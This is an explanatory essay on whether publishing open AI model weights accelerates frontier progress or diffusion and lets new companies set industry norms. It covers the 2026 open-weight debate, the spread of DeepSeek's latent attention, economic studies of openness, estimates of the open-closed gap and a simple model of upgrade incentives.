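# Does open release of frontier AI speed up progress and let new companies set the rules?

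## What open weights are and what is claimed for them

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough computing power can then run the model without the developer's help. Some developers keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the model, while others publish the weights for anyone to download.

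Supporters of publishing model weights say it speeds up the technology and lets young companies shape the practices of a new field. Critics answer that it spreads dangerous capabilities and that nobody can take the weights back once they are published. The dispute is several years old, but it sharpened in July 2026, when the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released a model close to the best American ones and the Trump administration reportedly considered banning Chinese open-weight models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

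### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's own website, app, or interface for other software. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, is closed. On 3 December 2026, it had the highest score of any publicly available model in the comparison in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). Measures like these, and the refusals that developers train into a model, are called safeguards. Customers can also lose access to a closed model. In June 2026, the US government effectively forced two earlier Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market for some time, citing security concerns.

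An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The strongest in December 2026 is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that its weights have been on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, since early November. Outsiders can run an open-weight model on private data without sending the data elsewhere. Companies can also serve it to paying customers or train it further, which is called fine-tuning and yields a derivative model. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were offering the previous version, Kimi K3, through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published its weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so running it requires owning or renting powerful hardware, but smaller open-weight models fit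 on a personal device.

Open-source AI is a stricter standard than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires the code as well as the weights, and enough information about the training data for someone else to build a similar system. Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium released in September 2025, meets a standard of this kind because its weights, data and training code are all public. Outsiders can examine its training data and repeat the training with changes, whereas users of a model that is only open-weight can only adjust the finished model.

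Hardly any prominent developer releases that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data information that the definition requires. Moonshot, to its credit, consistently says "open weight" and not "open source". According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), it also published a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure along with Kimi K3, so a release can include much more than bare weights without meeting the full standard.

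Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and Qwen3.8 from Alibaba. The number of American open-weight models is growing. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, and Nvidia and Meta also have open-weight models, as does Mistral in France. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell their strongest models only as services. The frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, is therefore closed. The open-closed gap, meaning the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, was about three months in Raschka's December comparison.

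Companies cannot be sorted into open and closed, because openness varies by model and can change over time. OpenAI publishes the weights of some models and withholds others. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed for its first twelve days, from 23 October to 4 November. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by former OpenAI executives, launched Inkling 2 Small in November as a closed model, with weights promised "at a later date", according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). By 1 December, Amazon (2026) was listing it among the open-weight models.

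### The claim as a chain

The case for open release, when people make it in full, has five links:

1. A developer publishes weights, and other people build on them.
2. Their building speeds up the technology.
3. Free weights lower the cost of entering the field, because a newcomer no longer has to train a model from nothing.
4. Some of those who enter are new entrants in a strict sense: companies with no older business in or near the field. They can do things that an established firm, which already earns money from an older product, would put off.
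5. The practices of these new entrants become the ground rules that everyone else follows.

Each step in the argument could be true or false independently of the others. For example, open weights might attract hundreds of startups that have no influence on the rules, or established firms might be the ones that build on open weights most successfully.

"Ground rules" covers four things: technical conventions, licences, safety practices and law. Moonshot illustrates all except law. Technical conventions are the shared formats that let one company's software work with another's. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reached the new model with a tool written for any "OpenAI-compatible" service. This worked because Moonshot accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Moonshot, the newcomer, is following a convention from a company whose best models are closed.

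A licence sets the terms on which others may use a developer's model, and Moonshot writes its own. Its Kimi K2 licence of July 2025 required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. The stricter Kimi K3 licence requires businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if their revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds 20 million dollars over twelve months.

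Safety practices are steps that developers take to keep their models from causing harm, though no law requires them. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot cut hacking material from the model's training data before it released the weights. This does not show whether other open-weight developers will do the same, and a practice is not yet a ground rule if only one company follows it.

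The last sense is law. A startup can lobby lawmakers or establish a practice before they legislate, but only governments can pass statutes. A company may therefore set the rules in one sense while following rules set by others in the other three, so the general claim that newcomers "set the rules" is too vague to test.

### Two meanings of progress

The second link is also ambiguous, because "speeding up the technology" can mean frontier progress (a rise in what the best model can do) or diffusion (the spread of existing capability to more users, firms and uses). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, referred to both when he wrote that open models "accelerate innovation and diffusion", as Fortune (2026) reported.

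Amazon's Ergo illustrates the difference between advancing the frontier and diffusion. On the index that Raschka uses, Ergo's score at release matched one that a closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 175 days earlier. By that measure, its release did not immediately advance the frontier. It did give every company with suitable hardware a strong model to run and alter as it liked, which is diffusion. A model released behind the frontier can advance it only indirectly, if later developers learn from it or build with it, or if competition from it pushes the leading developers to improve.

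Evidence that open models spread widely is easy to find. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to July 2026, according to the site's figures as reported by Xinhua. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text through OpenRouter in August were open-weight, according to Mozilla. However, downloads don't measure use, OpenRouter carries only part of the world's traffic, and developers in Mozilla's survey got open models into working products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Nor does any of this evidence measure whether open release will make the best model of 2027 better or bring it sooner. The spread of open models could even slow progress if cheap copies leave developers less money for the next training run.

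The AI researcher Andrew Ng made the negative version of the claim when he warned that a licensing requirement for large models would "dramatically slow down innovation". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, included his statement among the arguments for openness. Here too, "innovation" might mean better models or more products built on the existing ones.

### The letter of July 2026

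Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is the fullest recent statement of the case for openness. It came out a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which unsettled investors and prompted talk in Washington of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, observed that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot. Microsoft organised the letter, which 25 companies had signed at launch and 235 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

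The companies begin with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose shared code now supports most of the internet, and argue that AI developers face the same choice about whether to share their work. They say open weights let startups, universities and older businesses build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. They argue that competition then spreads from models to chips, cloud services and applications, and lowers costs, while customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, they argue that many outside reviewers find more flaws than a single developer does, and that defenders against AI-assisted attacks need models as capable as the attackers'.

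They also concede that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They respond that closed models carry risks too, since these can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways that no outsider notices. They want policymakers to provide computing power for startups and researchers, along with shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, as a normal technique that lawmakers should not confuse with theft.

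Open weights are less like open-source software than they seem, because nobody can read, correct and learn from weights line by line as a programmer can with source code. Users can retrain the weights and watch what changes, but unless the developer also releases the training data and code, it keeps much of the knowledge that went into the model.

In the letter, the companies make a real case for two of the five links, that others can build on released weights and that entry costs fall. On speed, they say in one sentence that competition spurs innovation, but they argue mostly about diffusion, writing that "Our AI leadership will be judged not by one frontier AI model". They offer no argument for the last two links. They name both startups and established businesses as beneficiaries without suggesting that newcomers are freer to act, and the only rules they discuss are those Washington might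 make. They also do not explain who will pay for the next frontier model if its weights are free. Hedlin, who wants more American open-weight models, acknowledges that some of the labs making them have trouble raising capital.

This is unsurprising in a letter written to head off restrictions, but it means that anyone who cites the letter to argue that open release lets new companies set the rules has to find that part of the argument elsewhere.

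The signatures are poor evidence, because most of the prominent signers stand to gain. Free models make it cheaper for organisations to run their own, and the more organisations do so, the more chips Nvidia can sell. Amazon, which signed after the launch, designed Ergo together with one of its own chips and said customers had been asking for an American open-weight model, according to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo*. Replit, which sells software tools built on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome the downward pressure on prices. OpenAI's motive is less obvious, but Forlini guesses that it wants to keep the government from deciding which models a company may offer.

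The list of signatories also fits awkwardly with the idea that newcomers will displace established companies. Most signatories are startups or investors in startups, such as Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. But IBM, Intel, Cisco, Siemens, SAP, Nokia, Comcast and Google also signed, so they evidently do not expect open weights to ruin them.

### The objection

Anthropic was the most prominent company to stay out, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Critics quoted by The Next Web said that Anthropic has an interest too, since it makes its money by selling access to closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that motive in a reply Anthropic published on 27 July. His concern was that it is very hard to apply guardrails to open-weight models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw the weights after release.

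The strongest form of the worry is that developers lose control of a model once they release its weights. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and close accounts because every request passes through its machines, but it can do neither when a downloaded copy runs on someone else's. The downloaded copy keeps its trained refusals, but whoever holds the weights can remove them by fine-tuning. If a dangerous ability is discovered a year later, the developer of a closed model can patch or retire it, while the developer of an open one can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch. Whoever releases weights therefore has to judge in advance everything that anyone might make the model do, including with methods that do not exist yet.

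The signatories of the letter accept the premise about control but dispute whether it makes the world more dangerous on balance. Amodei agrees that open weights widen access, give customers control, and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he rejects the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and he wants mandatory testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

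The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, had reached a similar view in 2023. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists faster progress among the benefits of openness and concludes that open-sourcing most software and AI had done more good than harm. It makes an exception for some highly capable models of the near future, whose risks might be extreme enough to outweigh the benefits.

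The irreversibility of open release is an objection only if the model can do something seriously dangerous and publishing it adds to the danger. This added danger, or marginal risk, is the harm a release makes possible beyond what closed models, older open models and other tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* provides a framework for assessing marginal risk and finds that some earlier studies of open models disagreed because they made different assumptions about it.

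## How an open release speeds up later work

An open release can help later developers in four ways. It saves them the cost of training a model from scratch, lets many groups try different changes at once, reveals a design they can copy, and allows research that requires access to the weights.

Figures from the Chinese developer DeepSeek suggest how much an open release can save in training costs. DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about 5.6 million dollars. Turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering, cost another 294,000 dollars. Both figures cover only the runs' computing time, but an outsider who starts from V3's weights can avoid the larger cost. The American company Fireworks similarly built on Moonshot's Kimi K3, training it further to reason at less length. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*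 lists the resulting model, Ember-1, from September 2026.

Published weights also let people try several improvements to one model at the same time. In September 2026, two successors to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 came out within a week of each other. Xiaomi kept the design and gave the model more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), while the developers of Naive-N0.5-Flash replaced part of the design with a mechanism from DeepSeek. Xiaomi could have tried both, but a company can only run the experiments its staff think of and have time for. The advantage is greatest when nobody knows which change will work, though groups that don't coordinate will often repeat each other's failures.

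Some research is impossible without the weights. Researchers have to read the numbers inside a model as it runs to trace how it arrives at an answer, and they have to train a model to test a new training method. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, recalls that researchers in the United States and China used Meta's Llama for their work when it was the best open model, and that Alibaba's Qwen has since become the default. Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, thinks this research influenced later models, though Meta rarely said how.

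Relying on one family of models can mislead researchers, however. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model on mathematics while rewarding its answers at random. Its score on a standard test rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards did little to improve Llama, so a training method that looks good on Qwen may work only because of something peculiar to Qwen. The researchers could discover this only because both families were open.

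### Latent attention, from DeepSeek to its rivals

Copying a design is the easiest of the four to trace, because developers of open models usually say what is in them. For example, DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention with its V2 model in May 2024 to cut the memory a model needs while it generates text.

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, every attention layer compares a list of numbers for the current token, called a query, with a list for each earlier token, called a key. The closer the match, the more the layer draws on a third list, that earlier token's value. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the software keeps them in memory. This store, the key-value cache, grows with every token, and for long texts it limits how many users a machine can serve.

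In the original form of attention, each layer has many "heads" that make these comparisons in parallel, each with its own keys and values. With *n* heads and *d* numbers in each list, the cache holds 2 × *n* × *d* numbers per token in every layer. DeepSeek-V2 has 128 heads with 128 numbers in each list, so it would need 32,768. Grouped-query attention, the usual way to shrink the cache, makes groups of heads share keys and values. With eight groups, the total would fall to 2,048.

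DeepSeek's method compresses the token's internal representation into a list of 512 numbers, the latent vector, and caches that instead of the keys and values. Two matrices can rebuild the keys and values of all 128 heads from it. The cache also holds a 64-number key, shared by all heads, that records the token's position. The total is 576 numbers per token per layer, or 28 percent of what grouped-query attention with eight groups needs. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* points out that compressing and rebuilding take some extra computation.

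In its paper *DeepSeek-V2* (2024), DeepSeek reported that the new model's cache was 93.3 percent smaller than that of its earlier 67-billion-parameter model (a parameter is another name for a weight). Latent attention doesn't account for all of this. V2 has 60 layers where the older model had 95, and DeepSeek also stored each cached number in about 6 bits instead of 16. At equal precision, the published dimensions of the two models imply a saving of about 82 percent:

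1 − (60 × 576) / (95 × 2,048) ≈ 0.82

DeepSeek kept latent attention in V3 and R1, and Moonshot used it in Kimi K2 in July 2025. Z.ai built GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7 with grouped-query attention, then switched to latent attention for GLM-5 in February 2026. In *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, Raschka counts latent attention or a close variant in 36 of the 138 models in his gallery. Developers other than DeepSeek built 30 of the 36, including Mistral Large 3 and 4, Tencent's Hy4, Baidu's ERNIE 5.5 Flash, Meituan's LongCat-2.5, the Indian model Sarvam 105B and the Russian GigaChat 4. He counts successive versions of a model separately, so the total overstates the number of independent decisions to adopt the method.

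Latent attention also saves memory in other companies' models. By the gallery's figures, Hy4, with 770 billion parameters, needs 93 kibibytes of cache per token. Nanbeige 4.3, with only 33 billion, needs 208 because all 52 of its layers use grouped-query attention. But 96 of the 138 models use grouped-query attention or a relative of it instead, and many of those save memory by limiting most layers to recent text.

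Rivals also built on each other's additions. DeepSeek's next idea was sparse attention, in which the model attends only to the most relevant earlier tokens instead of all of them. DeepSeek released it in an experimental model in September 2025, and Z.ai used it in GLM-5 less than five months later. Moonshot then converted the latent attention layers of Kimi K3 to sparse attention when it made Kimi K3.1 Pro. Z.ai used Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, a kind of layer that needs less compute, in GLM-5.3-Flash. Lambert thinks building on competitors' work lets Chinese labs settle on new standards faster than Silicon Valley, where researchers share secrets informally with friends.

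I would be wrong to credit all of this to open weights, though.

Competitors needed DeepSeek's equations, which a paper would have given them without any weights. Google similarly published the transformer, the design behind all these models, in a 2017 paper. DeepSeek's weights added a working example that others could test before committing to the design and that programmers could use to adapt the software that runs models. It is unclear whether latent attention has reached the frontier, because the leading closed developers don't disclose their designs.

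### What derivative counts leave out

Hugging Face counted reuse across its site in *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations*, published on 14 August. According to the passage that Constellation Research quotes, developers have published 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models together, and 82,506 derived from Google's models. They added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026, so at least a quarter of the total dates from this year. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Fortune (2026), presumably because it also counts those outside Hugging Face.

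These numbers show that people build on released weights on a large scale, but a derivative is not always an improvement. The third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed and ready-to-fine-tune copies of other developers' models. These copies are useful to people with less powerful computers, but they add no capability.

Most derivatives probably have few users. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 1.5 percent of the site's repositories receive 99.2 percent of downloads. But the count of derivatives also leaves out private ones. For example, a bank that fine-tunes Qwen on its own records has no reason to upload the result.

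The most reused models also tend to be small, rather than the ones closest to the frontier. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads in the site's history, according to The AI Wire, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, found at the start of 2026 that few people had adopted the models of Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax compared with Qwen. Few groups have the hardware to fine-tune a model with trillions of parameters, so people experiment least with the strongest open models.

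The biggest gap in the count is that it doesn't show what would have happened without an open release. Many of the people who fine-tuned Qwen would have used Llama if Alibaba had kept Qwen closed.

### Studies that isolate the effect of openness

Economists have come closer to answering that question for older technologies by comparing what people did with an open technology to what they did with a similar closed one.

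Boudreau (2010), in *Open Platform Strategies and Innovation*, studied 21 handheld computing systems between 1990 and 2004. Some owners of operating systems let independent hardware companies build devices that ran their systems, to varying degrees, and some also gave up part of their control over the system itself. Granting access sped up the development of new devices by up to five times. Giving up some control sped it up further, but the effect was about a tenth as large. Since the owners chose their own policies, some may have opened up when they expected demand to grow, which would inflate the estimate.

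Letting outsiders build on a technology seems to matter far more than letting them govern it. Open weights let outsiders build on an AI model, but a closed developer that sells access to its model also does, within limits. The relevant benefit of open weights is whatever they allow beyond what paid access allows.

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) makes a cleaner comparison, between human genes that the private company Celera sequenced first and genes that were public from the start. Celera charged companies for its data and restricted redistribution of each gene's sequence until the public Human Genome Project sequenced that gene too, within two years at most. The paper also follows Celera's genes as they became public. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent, measured by publications on what the genes do and by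 diagnostic tests. Celera's genes still lagged years after the restrictions ended, so even a temporary closure can have lasting effects.

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) found that patents on human genes had no sizeable effect on later work, on average. One likely explanation is that a patent has to disclose the invention, whereas Celera restricted the data itself. Closed models are more like Celera's data in this respect. However, a scientist who needed a particular gene had no substitute for it, while a researcher who can't get Claude's weights can often use Qwen instead. One more open model should therefore make less difference than Williams's figure suggests, unless it can do something that earlier open models can't.

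Watzinger and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, studied a case in which the government forced a company to open its technology. In 1956, Bell, the American telephone monopoly, settled an antitrust suit by agreeing to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge. These were about 1.3 percent of all patents in force in the United States. After the settlement, citations to Bell's patents in other companies' later patents rose by about 17 percent relative to citations to similar patents of the same age and field.

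Young and small companies were responsible for most of the increase, which occurred only outside telecommunications. The settlement barred Bell from most other businesses, so newcomers there could use its inventions without competing with it. In telephone equipment, Bell still dominated the market, and free patents had no measurable effect on innovation. This is the best historical support for the idea that open technology helps new entrants, but only where the established firm can't shut them out.

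There is also evidence that openness leads people to try a wider range of ideas. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray and colleagues, 2016) examines agreements from the late 1990s that made certain genetically engineered mice cheaper for academics to use. New researchers entered the field and pursued more varied lines of work. One would hope for the same result when many groups modify the same AI model.

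No comparable causal study of a weight release seems to exist yet. The large recent studies are descriptive. Lambert and Brand (2026) track the adoption of about 1,500 leading open models and find that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. *Economies of Open Intelligence* analyses 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models to measure how concentrated the downloads are. Neither has a comparison group to show what people would have done without a given release.

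Such a group is hard to find because developers choose which models to release, and another lab usually publishes a competing model within weeks. A developer that sold access to a model for several months before publishing the weights would provide a better test, since researchers could see what changed on the day of publication. Moonshot's twelve-day delay with Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably too short to provide such a test.

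### Do open models push the frontier or follow it?

The historical studies measure how much work builds on a technology, but not how good its best version gets. With AI models so far, it is fairly clear that closed developers reach new capabilities first and open ones follow. RedMonk (2026), a firm of industry analysts, observes that open projects typically led in web servers and programming languages, while closed products led in operating systems and mobile software. It puts AI models in the second group.

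*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that a closed lab started each one. OpenAI started the reasoning era with o1-preview in September 2024, and a revised version of DeepSeek's R1 matched it 8.5 months later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 started the era of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook it 4.8 months later.

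They conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. I'm not convinced that three eras are enough to establish a trend, and the result depends on which closed model is the starting point. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from the same period as Opus 4.5, scored higher on their tests, and open models took 6 months to pass it.

Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models also range from about two to six months. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked for the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open one.

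| Estimate | What counts as catching up | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Leading model not significantly better | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, same period | Open model scores strictly higher | 6 months on average |
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the day its weights came out | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | The same score a month later | 93 days |
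| Lambert, February 2026 | Overall judgement | About 6 months |

Much of the disagreement over the lag comes from how it is measured. The lag is shortest on the day an open model is released, then grows daily until the next one arrives. Epoch AI averages the lag over time instead of measuring it only on release days. Its main estimate also counts statistical near-ties as catching up, which shortens the estimated lag by two months.

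The choice of tests also affects the measured gap between models. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Kimi K2.6 at 54 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 60. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, on which the same two models, unchanged, scored 43 and 55, doubling the gap between them.

Most of these figures may understate the closed developers' lead. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about 7 months when tested on assembling IKEA furniture from photos, with a similar lag in cyber capabilities. Closed labs also finish models long before they sell them, and those unreleased models are the ones that matter for what advances the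 frontier. Cloutier and colleagues say that OpenAI completed GPT-4's training 218 days before releasing it.

Lambert describes the situation as "perpetual catch-up". Every four to six months, a new open model prompts claims that the gap with closed models is about to close, and then closed labs move on to more valuable tasks. Although Lambert is a prominent advocate of open models, he calls these claims overblown. He thought the status quo, in which open models lag by six to nine months, was by far the most likely future. He was surprised that the gap wasn't growing, because the leading American labs spend so much more. Open developers keep up partly through distillation, but Lambert expects that to help less as models learn more from practice and less from imitating other models.

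In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert predicted that the gap between open and closed models was more likely to grow than shrink, because closed labs increasingly train on specialised work that isn't on the public web. By Raschka's measure, the gap hadn't grown by December. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Lambert would presumably answer that benchmarks miss the difference. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. Cloutier and colleagues similarly prefer Claude Fable 5 to Kimi K3 in their own work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

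A steady gap between open and closed models doesn't show whether open models contribute to the frontier. The gap could stay the same if open models pushed closed developers to work faster, because both would speed up together, or if open developers simply copied the leaders. Most of the borrowing that outsiders can see is by open developers from closed ones, as when DeepSeek followed o1 with R1. Outsiders would see almost none of the borrowing in the other direction, because a closed lab that adopted DeepSeek's latent attention wouldn't have to tell anyone.

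Lambert expects open models to matter most for basic research and for the spread of AI around the world, both of which move more slowly than the frontier. He adds that language-model research now moves so fast that academic findings could reach the frontier sooner than they usually would. Competition might have an even faster effect. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the era of agents, compared with every 120 days in the reasoning era. Cheap open models may have added to the pressure to release faster, but the two companies were also competing with each other.

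## How free models change the incentive to fund the next frontier model

Competition from cheap open models may push closed developers to release faster, but it also takes customers from the companies that pay for the most expensive training runs. If those companies expect to earn less from their next model, they may spend less on it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this trade-off in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before the first GPT model existed. He used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code and research. He expected it to help in the short term because software and ideas cost almost nothing to copy, but only slightly because AI researchers already published much of their work. In the longer term, openness affects how much companies can earn from new research, and therefore whether they pay for it. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have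 argued that temporary monopoly profits raise the price of existing products but give companies a reason to invent new ones.

Bostrom thought progress would plausibly speed up if one lab were more open than its commercial interest requires, because other labs would gain its ideas and keep their own chance of profit. He found the effect of a law or norm pushing every lab towards openness ambiguous, because it would spread ideas but also cut what each lab can earn from an invention. Companies would still have some reasons to do research, since they need their own researchers to make use of other people's discoveries, have a head start while rivals copy them, and may sell a complement (a product that sells better when another gets cheaper). They would also waste less effort repeating each other's work and negotiating over patents. Nobody can tell from theory alone whether these benefits would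 outweigh the loss of earnings as an incentive. Bostrom added that people might be better off even if research slowed a little, since they would get existing technology cheaply, but that a large slowdown would probably outweigh this benefit.

Bostrom's favourable verdict on a single lab's choice to be open doesn't easily extend to open weights. He limited it to theoretical work and better methods, not "a particular product that directly competes with commercial alternatives". An open-weight model is such a product. A customer can use Kimi K3 instead of paying for Claude, but can't do much with a paper on latent attention. Bostrom also cited a growth model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which free inventions sometimes slow growth because they crowd out too much commercial research. And when several companies publish strong weights every few months, the situation for closed developers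 is closer to one where openness is the general practice than one where a single lab chooses it.

Bostrom worried more about safety than about speed. If every developer has the same algorithms, the leaders end up close together, and none of them can slow down without losing the lead. He imagined that a superintelligent AI's control mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could build it and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival go first. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. This concern applies even if openness doesn't speed up progress. Open weights could reduce spending on frontier models and also shrink the leader's margin, so slower progress would not necessarily be safer.

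### What an upgrade earns

A simple calculation shows when a free rival affects the decision to build a better model. Suppose that one company sells a closed model and that customers can use the best open model for nothing. Let *f*(*x*) be the daily value, to one customer, of a model that cost *x* to train. The open model cost *x* and the closed one cost *y*, which is more. A customer will pay at most the difference in value, *f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*), so with *n* customers over *m* days the company earns:

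*nm*(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*))

A better open model raises *f*(*x*) and so reduces this revenue. But a company deciding whether to train an upgrade, at cost *z*, has to compare revenue with the upgrade to revenue without it:

*nm*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*x*)) − *nm*(*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*)) = *nm*(*f*(*z*) − *f*(*y*))

The value of the open model doesn't affect the company's decision to upgrade, because it costs the company the same amount either way.

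This changes if the open model is about to overtake the current closed one. For example, one million customers might each value the open model at 2 dollars a day, the current closed model at 5 dollars and its upgrade at 8 dollars, over a period of 365 days.

| Open model | Revenue without upgrade | Revenue with upgrade | Upgrade adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 2 dollars | 1,095 million dollars | 2,190 million | 1,095 million |
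| Reaches 6 dollars after day 180 | 540 million | 1,450 million | 910 million |

For the first 180 days, the upgrade adds 3 dollars per customer per day in both cases. For the remaining 185 days of the second case, the old closed model would earn nothing because the free one is better, and the upgrade can sell for only 2 dollars. An upgrade that costs 1 billion dollars therefore pays for itself if the open model does not improve and loses money if it does.

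The upgrade's value depends on how much the open model improves and when. If the open model reached only 4 dollars, it would still be worse than the current closed model, and the upgrade would add 1,095 million dollars as before. If it reached 6 dollars after day 270 instead of day 180, the billion-dollar upgrade would break even. But if it matched the upgrade after 93 days, the gap between open and closed models in Raschka's December comparison, the upgrade would add only 279 million dollars.

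The biggest omission is competition between closed developers. If another company sells a model worth 7 dollars a day, that limits what a developer can charge for its upgrade, and an open model worth 6 dollars makes no further difference unless the rival's price is high. Some customers will also pay a great deal for a model that is slightly better at programming, while others only want help with emails, so a developer can keep its most demanding customers after it has lost the rest. It may also lose customers slowly, because switching takes work. All of these weaken a free rival's effect on the developer's decision to upgrade.

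It is harder to tell whether the other omitted factors raise or lower the incentive. Closed developers can copy designs from open models, which makes the upgrade cheaper. Nobody knows in advance when the next open model will arrive or how good it will be, and a company that prefers money now to money later will care most about the first few months. The number of customers may grow. Labs also train models for prestige and to attract researchers, and founders tend to believe they will succeed where the average company would not. A lab that is somewhat reluctant to push the frontier might hold back while its business is safe and speed up once free models threaten it. A government that had given up on catching up may start spending when an open model puts the frontier within reach.

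### Ball's argument and Stout's reply

After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, Dean Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter spending on AI infrastructure, cloudmagazin (2026) reported. Ball is a former White House adviser on AI policy who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI. When others challenged him, he distinguished adoption (diffusion) from development (frontier progress). He said open models speed up adoption about as much as closed ones do. But he thought they slow development considerably, because a company has little reason to spend billions on a training run if a free model will soon match the result.

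Ball's employer sells closed models, but he has also defended open ones. In Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, recorded earlier in 2026, he called open weights "the insurance policy" against governments that might restrict who can use AI. He was already worried about the economics, and said that a world in which models become commodities would be "really bleak". After Kimi K3, he went further and warned of "full AI communism" in a post quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

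Lambert supports open release but rejects the usual claim that it speeds up frontier progress. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he agrees with Ball that open models slow frontier progress, and he gives two reasons. Free models force the closed labs to accept lower profit margins, which leaves them less to reinvest. Investors also expect the labs to be worth less in the long run, so the labs raise less money. Lambert doesn't expect this to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He welcomes the slowdown because people would have longer to deal with each new capability and no single company would control as much of the technology.

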